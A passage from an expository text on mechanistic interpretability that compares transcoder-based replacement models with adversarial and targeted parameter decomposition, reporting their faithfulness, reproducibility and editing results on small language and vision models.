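Researchers can build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for every MLP in the network and leaving attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on an 18-layer language model. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

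Other tests give quite different figures. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that replacement models for four Qwen3 models matched the original's top token 97 to 99% of the time. They tested one position per prompt, with 50 prompts for each of three narrow tasks. They don't say whether the replacement models included error corrections, which would make agreement nearly automatic.

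*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos et al., 2026) found that small errors accumulate in vision models. Its cross-layer transcoders typically explained around 90% of the variance in MLP outputs. When they replaced all twelve MLPs of one model for every token, the model's accuracy on a standard image test fell from 61.7% to 51.1%. Replacing only the last five gave an accuracy of 62.1%.

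To study a single prompt, researchers usually build a *local* replacement model, which reproduces the original model exactly. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, it keeps the original's attention patterns and normalisation values fixed and adds back whatever the transcoder missed. For example, if an MLP returns (3, 1) and the transcoder returns (2, 1), the error term is (1, 0). Exact agreement is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good, because the replacement model would still match the original if the transcoder returned (0, 0), with an error term of (3, 1).

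The error terms are constants, so they don't respond when researchers change the activations. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested mechanistic faithfulness by making the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the mismatch grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but they matched the effects of changes slightly less well in direction and much less well in size.

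The circuits still make useful predictions. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first from the model. Mazur and colleagues built similar circuits for an image generator and used them to choose which latents to edit. These edits overcame the generator's bias towards an object's usual colour more often than editing the target latent alone did. Neither kind of circuit explains why the model attends to one token instead of another, because both hold attention patterns fixed.

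### The right output by the wrong method

In Olah's toy model from the first section, a transcoder memorised a repeated input, although the true model handles each number separately. Olah found that this happened only when the training data repeated an input and training also penalised the transcoder for using many latents. Repeating the input in 5% of samples was enough.

He also tested a remedy based on the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Consider the repeated input, whose first three numbers are 1. For those three places, the true Jacobian and that of the first section's memorising latent are

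| | True model | Memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 responds to inputs 1, 2, 3 by | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The outputs are identical, but the squared difference between the Jacobians is 6. Olah added this difference to the training loss, estimating it with random directions to save compute. The memorising latent disappeared, although some other latents stayed slightly misaligned. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds many small, unimportant entries to the Jacobian. A transcoder could also reduce the added loss in an unintended way, by learning latents with steep slopes that barely fire.

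An ordinary transcoder has to match the true output after every layer, which limits how far its method can diverge. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because its early latents can write the outputs of later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a two-layer network to show the consequence. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d:

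1. The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1).
2. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The trained cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly but used no second-layer latents. Its eight working latents formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and output both the intermediate values and the answer.

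For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e, g and the answer are all 1. If researchers set e to 0 after the first layer, the true network computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, but the transcoder still returns 1 because the lookup latent has already written the answer.

The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' design, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's output directions. One latent that writes a direction of length 1 to each of two layers has a joint length of √2, or about 1.41, while two latents that each write a direction of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. The penalty also levels off for strong latents, which further favours using a single latent.

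*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports signs of the same shortcut in language models. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits of these models. One reader objected that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The shortcut does lead to a wrong prediction for the intervention on e, although the error would never show up on the 16 training inputs.

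### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights into parts that add up to the original, rather than training a substitute, so any selection of parts adds up to weights the same network could have. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. Each of their parts was as large as the whole network, which made the method very computationally demanding. Later that year, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which used much smaller parts and removed them at random to find out which ones the network needed for a given input. Both groups worked mainly with toy models.

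Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete small language model with adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + Δ.

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. Its output is u(v · x), which is u scaled by how far the layer's input x points along v. There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and Δ always add up to exactly the weight matrix.

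A matrix has infinitely many such divisions, and the method looks for one in which each input needs few pieces. A separate neural network estimates each piece's causal importance g at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training then multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and one with g = 0.4 any strength from 0.4 to 1. Δ always has an importance of 0. Whatever the values of r, the masked network should give nearly the same predictions as the original.

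Training can't cover every set of masks, so it draws some values of r at random and finds others by gradient ascent, which searches for the masks that damage the predictions most. The complete loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original's predictions under the most damaging masks found |
| Stochastic reconstruction | the same divergence under random masks |
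| Importance minimality | the sum of gᵖ over all pieces and tokens |
| Frequency minimality | pieces that many tokens need |
| Delta penalty | the squared size of Δ |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the third term closer to a count of the pieces in use. The fourth term discourages pieces that do several unrelated jobs. If n tokens in a batch fully need a piece, the term adds an amount proportional to n log₂(1 + n). A piece that does one job on four tokens and another on four different tokens adds 8 log₂ 9, or 25.4. Splitting the jobs between two pieces reduces this to 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or 18.6. The third term is the same in both cases, so it does not encourage the split.

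### Removable together and removable in any combination

Suppose pieces A and B add 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removed all the unimportant pieces together could count both as unimportant. But removing only B raises the output by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues count pieces as unimportant only if removing any combination of them, fully or partially, preserves the output, so A and B must both count as important.

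Random masks can make a flawed decomposition look much better than it is, so the adversarial search looks for the worst mask instead. In the same example, the average squared error is 1.5 when A and B keep random fractions of their strength, but it is 9 in the worst case, where one keeps all of its strength and the other keeps none.

The stricter rule also excludes lookup tables, in which each training text has a separate piece that reproduces the original network's output on that text. Such a decomposition would pass if each text used only its own piece, but the stricter rule allows pieces for other texts to be present at any strength, and these would spoil the output. For the same reason, researchers can combine explanations from a decomposition that meets the rule. If one set of pieces explains one text and another set explains a second, the two sets together should work for both.

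Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model closes an angle bracket. When they removed every other piece, 14 pieces were enough to predict the bracket. The same 14 failed completely when the adversarial search chose how much of the other pieces to keep. A circuit found with adversarial masks for a similar prediction earlier in the same text had 162 pieces.

However, it would be unreasonable to expect perfect robustness. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Together they typically change the output by about 0.3, which the network can tolerate. But masks that removed only the negative ones would leave a total of about 500 × 0.01 = 5. To stop the search from exploiting such noise, the evaluation uses the same values of r for every text in a batch. It is still an open question how robust a faithful decomposition needs to be.

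### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embeddings. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. Each token used an average of 205 pieces. Even if all 205 came from the larger MLP matrices, they would contain less than 3% of the decomposed weights.

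| Pieces kept, without Δ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The first row for the pieces shows that they contain nearly everything the model uses. Keeping only the important ones raises the loss by 0.23, to the original model's level after about 12% of its training. Adversarial masks do much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal, and the decomposition only partly meets its own standard.

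The network that estimates importance is another weakness. By its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues note that if training used the importances directly as masks, this network could cheat and make reconstruction almost perfect. The random and adversarial masks limit this, but nobody has explained how the network determines which pieces a token needs.

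The method covers attention, which transcoders leave out. In the second layer, one pair of pieces makes tokens attend to the tokens just before them. The pair works across several attention heads, so researchers who study one head at a time would see only part of it. Removing the pair's query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs and measuring how much the loss rose. At the same sparsity, the pieces raised the loss less than transcoders trained to reconstruct each layer, under three ways of counting active parts. But the pieces had been trained to preserve the model's output. When the transcoders were trained on the output too, the advantage disappeared, and one set of transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the pieces.

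These output-trained transcoders did well only in the setting they were trained in. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some on the original model's activations and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The first kind raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations with errors. The second kind raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when given clean activations, so it had learned to correct the other transcoders' errors as well as to imitate its own MLP. The pieces raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. This consistency is better evidence of faithfulness than a single good score, although training with varied masks had also prepared the pieces for such changes.

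### The number of pieces and their identity

Feature splitting appeared to be absent when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available pieces. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counting pieces active at least once per million tokens, a different threshold from the one that gave 9,972. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

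The pieces may differ between decompositions even if their number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured what share of the parts in a small decomposition matched more than one part in a large one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. The share was 57% for ordinary transcoders and 2.7% for pieces. But a piece with no match also counts as unsplit, and similarity between decompositions of different sizes was low.

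Comparisons across random seeds confirm the concern. The table gives the average similarity between each part and its nearest neighbour in a second run.

| Part | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoder, trained on each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer | 0.61 |
| Transcoder, trained on the output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the output | 0.35 |
| Write directions u | 0.48 |
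| Read directions v | 0.52 |
| Whole pieces uvᵀ | 0.28 |

The similarity of two whole pieces is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, so it is usually lower than either one. If both were 0.7, the product would be 0.49. Even allowing for this, 0.28 is low, though far above the 0.01 for pieces before training. Pieces are about as reproducible as output-trained transcoders and clearly less reproducible than transcoders trained in the usual way.

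Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Neural networks have many equivalent solutions, and there may likewise be many equally faithful ways to divide one network's weights. They consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds. Given their adversarial results, runs with different seeds may instead differ because each is unfaithful in its own way. Comparing seeds after improving robustness would help distinguish the two explanations.

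The pieces are also not always atomic. Some took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the read direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Conversely, a mechanism that needs more than one dimension has to span several pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group pieces but rarely used it, and they did not tune the group size.

### Decomposing only part of the behaviour

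Full decomposition takes a lot of compute, and even this model is tiny by current standards. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the weights needed for chosen inputs and leaves everything else in a catch-all part of each matrix. Adversarial masks can remove any amount of the catch-all part on the chosen inputs, so the small pieces must reproduce the model's behaviour there without relying on it. The catch-all part stays at full strength on other text, and including that text in training also stops the pieces from interfering with unrelated behaviour.

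They applied this to the same four-layer model, using text in CSS, a language for styling web pages. The method found 1,638 pieces using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model made only of these pieces had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's strongest evidence comes from an edit to a 12-layer model that had memorised the conventional Python imports "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They took two pairs of pieces, each with one piece for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training hadn't optimised the pieces for such swaps, and these were the only two pairs they tried.

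Bushnaq and colleagues' own edit was less impressive. They successfully redirected one piece to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. Both edits involve short, easily isolated patterns.

Targeted decomposition also seems more reproducible. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model for the two import statements with two random seeds, and the pieces from the two runs matched closely, especially in their read directions. When they decomposed it for each statement separately, 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint decomposition had a strong match among the new pieces. Some of this agreement may come from the narrow task, since two short prompts confine the relevant activations to a small subspace. The pieces also describe only what the weights do in that subspace, so they may differ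 from those of a full decomposition. If the model has two mechanisms for one task, the method may put one of them in the catch-all part and miss it.

### Whether the weights are a better starting point

Requiring the parts to add up to the weights doesn't determine the parts. For example, the matrix of a layer that returns its two inputs unchanged is the sum of one part that copies the first coordinate and another that copies the second. It is also the sum of two parts that read and write along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If every input lies on one of the axes, the first decomposition needs one part per input and the second needs two. If every input lies on a diagonal, the reverse is true. The parts therefore depend partly on the training data, as an SAE's features do.

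The loss also depends on other choices, including how strongly to penalise frequent pieces and how hard to search for damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues call rank and frequency stand-ins for computational simplicity, which has no agreed measure, and don't claim their choices are the best.

Olah points out that the weights aren't canonical either. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the directions of any pieces that write to both that neuron and other neurons. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore have pieces that fail a cosine similarity test. Olah suggests comparing Jacobians across many inputs instead, because this rescaling doesn't affect them.

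Dividing the weights has so far improved faithfulness more than uniqueness. It keeps the network's own architecture, and it lets researchers apply a stricter test than reconstruction by removing the supposedly unused parts in any combination. But decompositions that differ only in their random seed still disagree about most of the individual pieces. A better test of uniqueness would also vary the penalties and the training text. Because different directions can have the same effect on the model, it would also compare what happens when researchers remove or rewire corresponding pieces.
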